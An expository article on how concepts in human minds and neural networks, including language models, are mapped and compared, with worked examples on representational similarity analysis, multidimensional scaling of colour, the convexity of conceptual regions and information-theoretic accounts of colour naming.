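# How the concepts inside a mind or a neural network can be mapped and measured

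## What a map of concepts is and how one is made

A concept is what an agent uses to treat different things as the same kind. A child who calls both a robin and a sparrow "bird" has the concept of a bird. On a loose reading of this definition, so does a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights) that puts photographs of the two into one class. Researchers who study minds, brains and machines want to know which concepts an agent has and how they relate to one another. A common method is to map them as a space in which each item is a point and the distance between two points represents how dissimilar the agent takes the items to be. Mapping this geometry has long been a central goal of cognitive science, as *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) recounts, but early attempts scaled badly because they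 relied on people rating items or comparing them two at a time. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of items, from 6 pairs for 4 items to 16,110 pairs for 180.

Whether a machine can have a concept depends on what we require for having one. The philosopher Tim Räz, in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023), ties concepts to abilities and does not require consciousness or mental states. He keeps an old distinction between a concept's extension, the collection of things that fall under it, and its meaning, which includes what follows from it (a cat is an animal, and usually has four legs and fur). The distinction matters for mapping because researchers nearly always specify a concept by supplying examples of it, which gives them part of the extension but leaves the meaning open.

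### What a category can look like

*Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes the activity of a brain region at one moment as a point in a space where each neuron's activity is one coordinate. Different objects produce different points. An agent's representation of an item is its internal state when it processes that item, written as a list of such coordinates.

A category can take several shapes in such a space. It may be a cluster, a group of points that lie closer to one another than to the rest, perhaps with the most typical member (the prototype) near the middle. It may instead be a region with no gap around it, as when birds and tools form one even cloud of points but a straight boundary still divides them. A concept may also be a direction, so that moving any point along it makes the item more animate or more polite. Some concepts, like shades of grey, come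 in an order and lie along a curve or a curved surface, which mathematicians call a manifold.

Kriegeskorte and Kievit think these differences affect what the agent can do next. If birds form a tight cluster, other brain regions can easily group them without regard to what separates a robin from a sparrow. If every bird is far from every other, it is easy to identify each one but harder to group them.

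### The steps

Every map starts with a choice of items, and a bad choice can make the whole map misleading. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, describe neurons in BERT, an early language model, that appeared to encode song titles when tested on one dataset and dates of historical events when tested on another. Photographs can mislead in a similar way because shape and texture go together in nature. If a person recognises a cat by its outline and a network recognises it by its fur, the two will seem alike until someone tests them on a cat-shaped object with the wrong texture.

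The next step is measurement. Researchers can treat the agent as a black box and collect its judgements, for example by asking people how similar two things are or which of three is the odd one out. Or they can record its internal state, with electrodes or a brain scanner in an animal or a person, or by copying the numbers out of a neural network. Only a neural network's state can be recorded exactly. A brain scan measures neural activity indirectly, and can blur or exaggerate the information the neurons carry.

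The researcher uses the measurements to compute a dissimilarity for every pair of items, then fits a geometry. For judgements, this often means searching for an arrangement of points whose distances match what people said. For internal states, each item already has coordinates, usually hundreds or thousands of them, and the researcher looks for a simpler shape within them. Finally, the researcher tests the result against a baseline, such as shuffled labels or an untrained network, and against items left out of the fit. If possible, the researcher also changes the agent's state to see what happens.

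### Where the numbers come from in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and turns each one into a list of 768 numbers, according to *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024). These lists then pass through a stack of layers, which each perform the same kind of calculation with different weights. The numbers inside the network at a given layer, for a given input, are called activations.

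In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, a layer does not replace the list it receives. It adds to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update for one token, leaving out some details, as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

where hₗ is the token's list after layer l, aₗ is the output of attention (the step that brings in information from other tokens) and fₗ is the output of a feed-forward step, which works on each token separately. This running list is the residual stream, and there is one for every token position. The view of the transformer as a set of parts that all take from and add to this stream goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, from the AI company Anthropic. Because every part adds its output to the same stream, what a part in an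 early layer writes there can reach any later part directly, which in effect connects layers that are not next to each other, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. After the final layer the model converts the list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

To find the point where "robin" lies for a language model, a researcher runs the model on text about robins, picks a layer and a token position, and copies the residual stream there. A different layer or sentence would give a different point. Averaging over many sentences helps, but it hides how the representation depends on context.

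### Measuring with four items and two agents

The usual tools are easier to follow with a made-up numerical example. Suppose agent A represents each item with two numbers and agent B with three.

| Item | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| robin | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| sparrow | (2, 1) | (2, 3, 3) |
| hammer | (5, 4) | (7, 3, 4) |
| saw | (5, 6) | (5, 5, 8) |

Euclidean distance is straight-line distance, d(x, y) = √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)². For agent A, the robin and the hammer differ by 4 on one coordinate and 3 on the other, so they are √(16 + 9) = 5 apart. The robin and the sparrow are 1 apart.

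Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two lists, measured from the origin, and ignores their length: cos(x, y) = Σxᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), where ‖x‖ is the length of x. It is 1 when two lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In agent A it is 0.95 for robin and sparrow but 0.99 for robin and hammer, so by this measure the robin is more like a hammer than like another bird. Both measures are valid, but they capture different properties, so a map made with one may not agree with a map made with the other. *THINGSvision*, a software package for extracting activations from networks, lets the user choose the measure and also offers correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two lists and so ignores their overall level of activity.

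Researchers often look for clusters with k-means. They choose k, place k centres, assign each point to its nearest centre, move each centre to the mean of its points, and repeat the last two steps until nothing changes. The aim is to minimise Σⱼ Σ(x in cluster j) ‖x − mⱼ‖², where mⱼ is the centre of cluster j. With k = 2, agent A's items split into birds around (1.5, 1) and tools around (5, 5). The method returns k clusters whether or not the data has any, so the split alone is weak evidence that the clusters are real.

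Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. The first component is the direction w of length 1 that maximises the variance of Σwᵢxᵢ. For agent A it runs from the birds to the tools and holds about 96 per cent of the variance, so a single line would be a fair summary. With 768 dimensions, a flat picture can leave out much more. Elman applied the method to a small network as early as 1991, to trace how the network's state moved as it processed a sentence word by word (surveyed by Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

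Two further quantities come from information theory and do not depend on the distances between items. Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable, in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). If each of the four items is equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X | Y) is the entropy of X that remains once Y is known. Hearing "bird" leaves two equally likely items, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the word gives 1 bit of information about the item. The information bottleneck, a method for weighing the complexity of a category system against the meaning it keeps, uses both quantities.

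### Comparing two maps

Agent A has two coordinates and agent B has three, and nothing says that the first coordinate of one corresponds to the first of the other. The same difficulty arises between a brain and a network, or between two people's brains. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), the paper that proposed the method of that name, gets around it by comparing the distances and leaving the coordinates aside. Each agent gets a dissimilarity matrix, a table with the dissimilarity of every pair. Here are the Euclidean distances for agent A:

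| A | robin | sparrow | hammer | saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 6.40 |
| sparrow | 1.00 | 0 | 4.24 | 5.83 |
| hammer | 5.00 | 4.24 | 0 | 2.00 |
| saw | 6.40 | 5.83 | 2.00 | 0 |

And for agent B:

| B | robin | sparrow | hammer | saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 0 | 3.00 | 7.00 | 9.00 |
| sparrow | 3.00 | 0 | 5.10 | 6.16 |
| hammer | 7.00 | 5.10 | 0 | 4.90 |
| saw | 9.00 | 6.16 | 4.90 | 0 |

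Each table is symmetric, so only the six numbers on one side of the diagonal matter. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between agent A's six numbers and agent B's is 0.89. Researchers often prefer Spearman's correlation, which replaces each number with its rank, because they usually have no reason to expect the distances in two agents to be proportional. The two agents rank the pairs identically except that robin–hammer and sparrow–saw are swapped, so the Spearman correlation is 0.94.

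Agent B's four items can be labelled in only 24 ways, and both the correct labelling and one that wrongly exchanges robin with saw and sparrow with hammer score 0.94. Those two are about 8 per cent of the possible labellings, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. Real studies run the same check on more data. In *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques*, researchers compared the activity of monkeys' neurons with the positions of objects on a screen, shuffled the position labels 1,000 times, and counted a correlation as significant only if it was higher than 95 per cent of the shuffled ones.

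*Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) compares language models with brain regions over 180 concepts, using a 180 × 180 matrix for each and a Spearman correlation between the two. It repeats the comparison for every layer of each model and several ways of combining tokens, then reports the best setting. This is a reasonable way to compare models with each other, but it raises every score somewhat, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high partly by chance.

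Representational similarity analysis can also rate two systems as very different when they hold exactly the same information. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine, for example, one system that devotes 99 per cent of its neurons to signal A and 1 per cent to signal B, and another that does the reverse. Regression, which learns to predict one system's activity from the other's, would rate these two systems as identical.

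### Reading out, shape and use

Three claims about a map are easy to confuse: that some information can be read out of the agent's state, that the state has a certain geometry, and that the agent uses that geometry.

Reading out is the weakest of these methods. A researcher trains a simple classifier, often called a probe, to tell from a network's activations whether an item is a bird. If the probe succeeds on new items, the activations contain that information. One such method, which Räz discusses, takes activations for examples of a concept and for random counterexamples, finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups, and uses the direction at right angles to that boundary as the concept's vector. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers catalogued many things that can be read out of networks this way. Barez and colleagues urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of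 information.

Decoding accuracy does not show how concepts are arranged relative to one another. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a brain-scanning study in which researchers used brain activity to decode which colour a person was looking at. Decoding was most accurate in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but the arrangement of colours matched human perception in V4, a later area, and not in V1. Judging by decoding accuracy alone, a researcher would have picked the wrong area as the likely basis of perceived colour.

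A good geometry also doesn't show which coordinates an agent uses. In the toy example, suppose agent A decides between "bird" and "tool" by checking whether the first coordinate is below 3.5, and never uses the second. The second coordinate separates birds from tools just as well (1 and 1 against 4 and 6), so a probe trained on it classifies all four items correctly. That coordinate is also included in the calculation of every distance in the matrix, and nothing in the map shows that A ignores it.

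An intervention can show which coordinate agent A uses. If we add 4 to the robin's second coordinate, the agent still answers "bird", but if we add 4 to the first, it answers "tool". The equivalent in a language model is steering. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the concept's vector and α sets the strength, and checks whether the output changes as the map predicts. Muttenthaler and colleagues mention an early case in which Zou and colleagues looked for dimensions related to honesty in a model and then manipulated them to make honest behaviour more likely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, includes interventions in its definition of a circuit, the set of parts in a network that together carry out some behaviour.

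Steering can also mislead. For agent A, a natural choice of v is the mean of the tools minus the mean of the birds, or (3.5, 4). Adding v to the robin makes the agent call it a "tool", as the map predicts, but more than half of v's length comes from a coordinate the agent ignores. The result therefore shows only that some part of v matters. Testing each part separately would help show which one, and testing random vectors of the same length would help show whether any large enough push changes the answer.

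A concept that researchers attribute to a network may be their own rather than one the network has learned. Räz gives the example of a network that learned to classify hangars and airfields and seemed to learn "airplane" in the process. It may have learned that concept, or it may instead respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars, which people see as a plane. A steering experiment that used only ordinary photographs of planes could not distinguish these possibilities, because the same vector would fit both descriptions.

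Researchers can rarely steer the activity in people's brains, so they test instead whether its geometry predicts behaviour. Kriegeskorte and Kievit report a study of English and Japanese speakers who listened to the sounds "la" and "ra". The more dissimilar the two activity patterns were in a listener's right primary auditory cortex, the better that listener could tell the sounds apart. The overall amount of activity there did not predict this ability. Such a link to behaviour is more informative than a map alone, but it is still a correlation, and an area that merely receives the distinction from elsewhere could show the same one.

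## Colours arranged by similarity

In 1954 the psychologist Gösta Ekman published ratings of how similar people find 14 colours, with wavelengths from 434 nanometres (violet) to 674 nanometres (red). Thirty-one people rated each of the 91 pairs from 0 (no similarity) to 4 (identical). Researchers still use the average rating for each pair, divided by 4 to give a value between 0 and 1, according to RDocumentation, a reference site for the statistics language R.

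Violet and red are the furthest apart in wavelength, but their average similarity is 0.16, compared with only 0.02 for violet and a yellow at 584 nanometres, so similarity does not simply follow wavelength. Ekman summarised the ratings with five factors. In 1962 the psychologist Roger Shepard showed that two dimensions were enough. On his map the colours lie in the order of the spectrum around a rough circle, with a gap between red and violet where the purples, which no single wavelength produces, would go.

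### How scaling turns ratings into a map

Shepard's method was multidimensional scaling. It starts from a dissimilarity δᵢⱼ for every pair of items (1 minus the similarity will do) and looks for points whose distances dᵢⱼ match. The researcher chooses a number of dimensions, and a computer makes a first guess at the positions, measures the mismatch, moves the points a little to reduce it, and repeats until no small move helps. The usual measure of mismatch is stress, which the mathematician Joseph Kruskal introduced in 1964:

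stress = √[ Σ(dᵢⱼ − f(δᵢⱼ))² / Σdᵢⱼ² ]

Both sums run over all pairs. In metric scaling, f leaves the dissimilarities as they are or rescales them. In nonmetric scaling, f can be any function that never decreases, and the computer refits it at every round, so only the order of the dissimilarities matters. The ranking of 91 pairs still constrains the map tightly, because fourteen points in a plane have only 28 coordinates, and four of those just set the map's position, size and orientation.

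In a made-up example with four colours, people rate neighbours on the colour circle as 5 apart and opposites as 7 apart. One of the best arrangements on a line puts red at −5, yellow at −2, green at 2 and blue at 5. In a plane, we can place the colours at the corners of a square with sides of 5.

| Pair | Dissimilarity | Distance on the line | Distance in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| red–yellow | 5 | 3 | 5 |
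| yellow–green | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| green–blue | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| blue–red | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| red–green | 7 | 7 | 7.07 |
| yellow–blue | 7 | 7 | 7.07 |

With f(δ) = δ, the squared errors on the line add up to 34 and the squared distances to 232, so the stress is √(34/232) = 0.38. Most of it comes from blue and red, which are neighbours but end up at opposite ends of the line. In the square, the stress is 0.007. Folding the square very slightly along a diagonal, into a third dimension, would bring the stress to zero, but we would learn nothing from the fold.

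Choosing the number of dimensions takes some judgement. In practice, researchers look for the point after which stress stops falling by much, and prefer a map whose axes they can interpret. Scholz (2025), in *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World*, says to choose the number with the lowest stress. Taken literally, that rule would nearly always favour more dimensions, because an extra dimension can never make the best fit worse.

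Ekman's circle arises in the same way as the square. Each colour resembles its neighbours, and from violet to red along the spectrum, similarity to violet falls almost to nothing and then rises again. That rise is stronger evidence for a circle than the bend alone, because it would not occur if the colours lay on a line, whereas scaling can bend even a true line into an arch. This happens when people rate all distant pairs near zero, because no straight line can place all those pairs equally far apart.

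The circle can also appear when people compare colours without seeing them. In *A Semantic Space of Color Names*, three Russian subjects learned arbitrary three-letter names for 20 colours, then rated the differences between the colours from the names alone. After a little training, the names fell into four clusters (violets, blues, greens, and yellows through reds). After more training, scaling the ratings gave the full circle. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the circle describes how people remember colours as well as how they see them.

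Scaling produces a map from almost any table of numbers, so a neat map doesn't prove that the judgements have a geometry. Ennis and Zaidi (2019), in *Geometrical structure of perceptual color space*, complain that researchers rarely test whether they do. They had people set the colour that looked midway between two others, to test directly how betweenness behaves.

### Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces

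The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors built a general theory of concepts on maps like this one, most fully in his book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). The axes of a conceptual space are quality dimensions, the ways in which things can differ. The three dimensions of colour are hue (which runs in a circle), saturation and brightness. As Scholz explains, Gärdenfors takes from Shepard the rule that similarity s decays exponentially with distance d, so s = e^(−cd), where c is a positive constant. If two colours are already far apart, moving them further apart therefore reduces their similarity only slightly.

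A colour cannot have a hue without also having some brightness, and people process the two together. Psychologists call such dimensions integral, and Gärdenfors calls a set of integral dimensions that is separable from all other dimensions a domain. In his terms, a property, such as green, is a region in one domain. A concept, such as apple, combines regions from several domains (colour, taste, shape) with information about how much each domain matters and how the regions are related. Adjectives typically express properties, and nouns typically express concepts.

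His best-known claim is that natural properties are convex regions, so if two shades are both green, every shade between them is green too. This excludes artificial properties such as "green before a certain date and blue after it". Convexity also fits well with prototypes, because putting each new item in the category with the nearest prototype divides the space into convex regions, a division called a Voronoi tessellation. An agent that categorises this way needs to remember only the prototypes.

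The proof is short. A point x is at least as close to prototype p as to prototype q when

‖x − p‖² ≤ ‖x − q‖²

Multiplying out gives ‖x‖² on both sides. It cancels, and what remains is

2(q − p) · x ≤ ‖q‖² − ‖p‖²

This inequality has the form a · x ≤ b, which describes all the points on one side of a flat boundary. If x and y both satisfy it, so does any point tx + (1 − t)y between them (with t from 0 to 1), because a · (tx + (1 − t)y) = t(a · x) + (1 − t)(a · y) ≤ b. The cell of p is the set of points that satisfy one such inequality for every other prototype, so it contains all the points between any two of its members and is therefore convex.

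The cancellation is essential, and it fails when an agent gives its prototypes different weights. For example, if prototype P is at (0, 0) and Q is at (3, 0), the agent might double its distances to Q, perhaps because it has met few examples of Q's category.

| Point | Distance to P | 2 × distance to Q | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 4 | P |
| (4, 0) | 4 | 2 | Q |
| (7, 0) | 7 | 8 | P |

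The middle point lies exactly between two members of P but belongs to Q. The boundary is now a circle of radius 2 around (4, 0), and P's region is everything outside the circle.

A different way of measuring distance can also make a region non-convex. City-block distance adds up the differences on each dimension, like a walk along a street grid. With P at (0, 0) and Q at (8, 4), the point (5, 0) is 5 from P and 7 from Q, and the point (1, 8) is 9 from P and 11 from Q, so both belong to P. But the point halfway between them, (3, 4), is 7 from P and 5 from Q, so it belongs to Q. Convexity therefore depends on the distances being Euclidean. Euclidean distance fits people's judgements of single colour patches, but city-block distance may fit better for simple stimuli that vary on clearly distinct dimensions.

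### Testing convexity in 110 languages

The main evidence on whether people's colour categories are convex comes from the World Color Survey. Kay and Cook's *World Color Survey* describes it as a test of Brent Berlin and Paul Kay's 1969 claims that all languages name colours under common constraints and that they tend to acquire basic colour terms in a partly fixed order. The researchers interviewed an average of 24 speakers per language across 110 unwritten languages. Each speaker named 330 coloured chips one at a time, then picked the best examples of the main terms from a chart. The chips cover 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten steps from white to black.

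*Natural color categories are convex sets* (Jäger, 2009) used these data to test Gärdenfors's claim. Jäger placed the chips in CIELAB, a standard colour space with one axis for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. It was designed so that straight-line distance would track perceived difference. For each pair of a speaker's categories, he looked for the plane that best separated them. The chips that fall on a category's side of all its planes form a convex set, and his score is the share of the 330 chips that keep their original category after this step.

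The raw answers scored 77.9 per cent on average, but they are noisy. For example, one speaker of Central Tarahumara, a language of Mexico, had two stray blue chips in the middle of the green area. Jäger therefore wrote each speaker's terms as separate lists of 330 ones and zeros, ran a principal component analysis on all the lists, and kept only the first ten components, which account for 62 per cent of the variance. He then assigned each chip to the term with the highest cleaned-up value. The average score rose to 93.9 per cent, compared with 65.3 per cent when he shuffled each speaker's labels at random and repeated the procedure.

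The clean-up clearly helps, and because it uses everyone's answers, it pulls each speaker's answers towards patterns common to many languages. But it uses no information about positions in CIELAB, so it has no built-in bias towards regions that are convex there. The choice of ten components also matters little, because the average stays above 90 per cent for any number up to 35. Jäger also points out that his method may miss the best plane, so his figures are lower bounds.

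Shuffled labels are an easy baseline to beat, though. They scatter each category across the whole chart, so nearly any system of solid patches would look convex by comparison. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, set a harder test with the same survey. They made 39 shifted versions of each language's system by sliding its categories around the hue axis of the chart, which keeps the categories in one piece but puts their borders in the wrong places. To score convexity, they took the smallest convex region around each category and computed how much of it the category fills. The real systems scored high, but so did the shifted ones, and only 13 per cent of the real systems were more convex than all their shifted versions. Measuring how efficiently a system communicates colours separates real systems from shifted ones far better. Colour terms seem to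 be roughly convex, but convexity doesn't seem to explain why languages have the terms they do.

### The case against convexity

Colour is also the domain most favourable to the convexity claim. In *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, Hernández-Conde argues that none of Gärdenfors's reasons forces us to accept convexity in general. He mainly disputes the link with prototypes. He calls a region star-shaped if it has some point P from which a straight line to any member stays inside the region. A five-pointed star meets this definition but isn't convex, because a straight line between two of its tips can pass outside it. Hernández-Conde argues that prototype theory only requires a star-shaped region with the prototype as P, since typicality depends on closeness to the centre and not on what lies between two outlying members.

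He proves that nearest-prototype categories are star-shaped. A short version of the proof uses the triangle inequality. Suppose an object O is nearest to prototype P, and A lies on the straight line between them. Then d(A, P) = d(O, P) − d(O, A). For any other prototype Q, this is at most d(O, Q) − d(O, A), which by the triangle inequality is at most d(A, Q). So A also belongs to P's category. The proof does not require distances to be Euclidean, and it covers the city-block case in which convexity failed.

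Hernández-Conde uses unequal weights to argue against convexity, but they are also a problem for star-shapedness. In the example above, P's region isn't star-shaped, because a straight line from P to (7, 0) crosses Q's region, and from any other centre the line to some part of P's region crosses it as well. Anyone who wants to replace convexity with star-shapedness has to restrict the weights too.

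Gärdenfors's argument that convex regions save memory and effort has a similar weakness. Hernández-Conde agrees that a mind would save a lot by storing only prototypes and comparing new items with them, but says the saving would be the same whatever shape the regions took. He adds that the evidence comes almost entirely from perception, especially of colour, a limit Gärdenfors has acknowledged.

Some categories outside perception do not seem to be convex. Imel and Zaslavsky mention Northern Paiute, a language in which grandparents and grandchildren use the same terms for each other, although parents and children stand between them on any family tree. They also describe walking directions in which "straight" covers forward and backward while "turn" covers left and right, so each word names two opposite arcs of a circle, separated by the other word's arcs. In their mathematical model, such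 a system can be an optimal way to communicate. The direction categories would be convex on a map where forward and backward are the same point, and one could argue that the original map is wrong. But convexity no longer rules anything out if we may redraw the map whenever a category fails the test.

A better defence derives convexity instead of stipulating it. *The evolution of convex categories* (Jäger, 2007) shows that convex categories can emerge from the evolution of communication strategies under very general assumptions. The problem of weights also has a partial answer. If the agent subtracts a fixed bonus from its squared distance to a favoured prototype, instead of multiplying the distance, the ‖x‖² terms cancel as before and the cells remain convex. These replies make convexity likely where distances are Euclidean and prototypes are suitably weighted, but they don't establish the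 claim that Hernández-Conde attacks, which is that all concepts must be convex.

### Whether similarity is a distance at all

In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky raised a deeper objection, arguing that human similarity judgements break two rules that any distance must obey. A distance must be the same in both directions (symmetry), and going from a to c via b can never be shorter than going directly (the triangle inequality). But people said that North Korea was more similar to China than China was to North Korea. They also found Jamaica similar to Cuba (both are Caribbean islands) and Cuba similar to the Soviet Union (both were communist), but did not find Jamaica similar to the Soviet Union.

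Tversky proposed to compare lists of features instead:

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

Here A and B are the features of a and b, f measures how much a set of features matters, and θ, α and β are weights. Suppose f counts the features in a set. North Korea and China share 3 features, North Korea has 1 of its own, and China has 6. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the similarity of North Korea to China is 3 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 1.9, but that of China to North Korea is 3 − 3 − 0.1 = −0.1. The two differ because features that only the first item, the subject of the comparison, has carry more weight than those that only the second has.

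Defenders of geometric models usually account for asymmetric similarity judgements by adding a correction to the distance. In 1978 Carol Krumhansl proposed a correction for how crowded the space is around each item, with different weights for the first and second items. Others add a bonus when a well-known or typical item serves as the standard of comparison. The map stays symmetric, and the asymmetry comes from how people use it. Colours seem to need such a correction too, because Eleanor Rosch found in 1975 that people treat an off-red as closer to pure red than pure red is to off-red. Ekman's table has only one number per pair, so it couldn't show such an effect.

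If ratings give only the order of the dissimilarities, adding the same constant to all of them is allowed and can remove a violation of the triangle inequality. Dissimilarities of 1, 2 and 9 violate it because 9 is more than 1 + 2, but adding 6 to each gives 7, 8 and 15, which satisfy it because 15 equals 7 + 8. A more psychological explanation, which suits Gärdenfors's theory, is that attention shifts between comparisons. People compare Jamaica and Cuba mainly on location, and Cuba and the Soviet Union mainly on politics. This is plausible, but it requires a different map for each comparison, and unless something fixes the attention weights in advance, shifting attention could explain almost any result.

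Tversky thought that a few continuous dimensions suited colours and tones. He mainly criticised using them for things like faces and countries, which people seem to describe by many separate features. His objections therefore weaken the case for Ekman's circle less than the case for mapping every concept in the same way.

### Looking for the same dimensions in language models

Collecting human ratings is slow, so researchers have looked for conceptual spaces in language models. Recent models do fairly well on perceptual qualities when researchers ask about them directly, even though they learn from text, where writers rarely mention the obvious and "green banana" turns up more often than "yellow banana". In *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025) went further and tried to read the dimensions from the models' internal representations.

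Kumar and colleagues use taste as their main example. They give a model a phrase such as "food item banana" in a prompt that asks for a one-word description, and take the model's internal state at the last token, scaled to length 1, as the embedding of the banana. For the direction of sweetness, they embed a description of a prototype, "a very sweet food". The sweetness of a banana is then the dot product of the two embeddings, emb(banana) · emb(a very sweet food), where a larger value means sweeter. Another way to find the direction is to subtract the average embedding of some bland foods from that of some sweet ones, but the result depends heavily on the foods chosen. If banana is the only sweet example, the direction may capture yellowness.

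Without further training, Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, picked the right one of two foods in 53.5 per cent of cases, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The test used human ratings of 590 foods for sweetness, sourness, saltiness, bitterness, fattiness and umami. The embeddings of general descriptions lay in a different part of the space from those of actual foods, so the researchers trained the model further on 123 properties, such as "long river", each with seven examples and four properties that the examples lack. This training moves the embedding of a property's description closer to the average of its examples and further from the four wrong descriptions. Accuracy rose to 72.4 per cent. When the researchers also trained the model to rank rocks, odours and music by perceptual qualities, with no taste ratings in the training data, accuracy was 72.6 per cent.

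The scores also reflect degree to some extent. Across all 590 foods, the predicted sweetness correlated at 0.75 with the average human rating. The model did worst on foods of middling sweetness and rated coffee with sugar far too high. Larger models aren't reliably better at this. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo2, another open model, beat the 13-billion one on average. Asking OpenAI's GPT-4.1 directly which of two things ranks higher worked much better than this method on numerical facts about the world and on physical sizes and weights.

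These results show that a model's state contains usable information about sweetness, but the model may not have had a clear sweetness axis before the extra training, which did much of the aligning. Kumar and colleagues also tested rankings one quality at a time. They expect distances in their six-dimensional taste space to predict how similar people find two foods, but they leave that test, the one closest to Ekman's, to future work.

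In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared language models' representations of colour words with the positions of the same colours in CIELAB. The two arrangements matched better than chance, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. In 2024 Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked several GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, and scaling the ratings reproduced the colour wheel. The models were given each colour only as the code that web pages use for it, which states the amounts of red, green and blue. A model could work out a rough similarity from the digits, and it will also have read many descriptions of the colour wheel. Agreement with people's ratings is therefore weaker evidence about how a model represents colour than it would be for a person who had seen the colours but never read about them.

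## Colour names and the information they carry

Languages differ in how many names they have for colours. Ejagam, a language of Nigeria and Cameroon, has three major colour terms, Cofán in Ecuador has six, and English has eleven. If people everywhere perceive colours in roughly the same way, a map of how similar colours look can't by itself explain why people name them so differently.

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, argue that each language balances the speaker's benefit from having few distinctions to make against the listener's benefit from knowing exactly which colour the speaker means. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and two colleagues introduced in 1999, measures both in bits.

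### Cost and accuracy

Suppose a speaker has a colour U in mind and says a word W, and a listener tries to work out the colour. Because perception is imprecise, the speaker's meaning M is a belief m(u) that spreads some probability over similar colours. The prior p(m) is how often speakers need to express each meaning. A naming system is the full set of probabilities q(w|m) that a speaker with meaning m uses the word w. When the listener hears w, the best guess is m̂(u), the average of the meanings w could express, weighted by their probability given w.

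The cost (or complexity) of the system is the mutual information between meanings and words:

I(M; W) = Σ p(m) q(w|m) log₂ [q(w|m) / q(w)]

Here q(w) is how often speakers use the word w overall. This quantity is zero if speakers use one word for everything, and it grows as they make finer and more consistent distinctions.

The accuracy is I(W; U), the number of bits the word gives the listener about the colour. It equals I(M; U), which does not depend on the choice of words, minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, D[m‖m̂] = Σ m(u) log₂ [m(u) / m̂(u)]. The divergence measures how far the listener's belief, m̂, is from the speaker's, m, and is zero when they are the same.

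The best naming system is the one that minimises

F = I(M; W) − β I(W; U)

where β is the trade-off parameter, the number of bits of cost that one bit of accuracy is worth. A word can't tell the listener more about the colour than it tells about the speaker's meaning, so accuracy never exceeds cost. If β is 1 or less, F therefore can't fall below zero, and a single word for everything already achieves zero.

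### Four colours and two words

Take four colours that speakers mention equally often, and suppose that people sometimes confuse red with orange and green with blue.

| Colour the speaker has in mind | Red | Orange | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| orange | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| green | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| blue | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Each row is one meaning m(u). A sensible language has one word for red and orange and another for green and blue, while a silly language groups red with green and orange with blue. In both languages, speakers use the two words equally often, so H(W) is 1 bit, and the meaning fully determines the word, so H(W | M) is 0. The mutual information between meaning and word, H(W) − H(W | M), is therefore 1 bit in both.

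Before hearing a word, the listener has 2 bits of uncertainty about the colour. In the sensible language, the word for red and orange leaves the listener with the average of the first two rows, (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05), which has an entropy of 1.469 bits. The other word leaves the same entropy, so the accuracy is 2 − 1.469 = 0.531 bits. In the silly language, the word for red and green leaves the listener with (0.325, 0.175, 0.325, 0.175), which has an entropy of 1.934 bits, so the accuracy is only 0.066 bits.

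The next table adds three systems: one word for all the colours, a separate word for each colour, and a "soft" version of the sensible language in which speakers use the expected word 80 per cent of the time and the other word 20 per cent.

| System | Cost | Accuracy | F at β = 1.7 | F at β = 5 | F at β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft | 0.278 | 0.173 | −0.02 | −0.59 | −3.19 |
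| Sensible | 1 | 0.531 | 0.10 | −1.66 | −9.62 |
| Silly | 1 | 0.066 | 0.89 | 0.67 | −0.32 |
| Four words | 2 | 0.605 | 0.97 | −1.02 | −10.09 |

Of these five systems, the soft one is best at β = 1.7, the sensible one at β = 5 and the four-word system at β = 20. The silly system is never best. The soft system does well at low β because it gets 0.62 bits of accuracy for each bit of complexity, compared with 0.53 for the sensible one. Inconsistent naming can therefore be efficient at low β.

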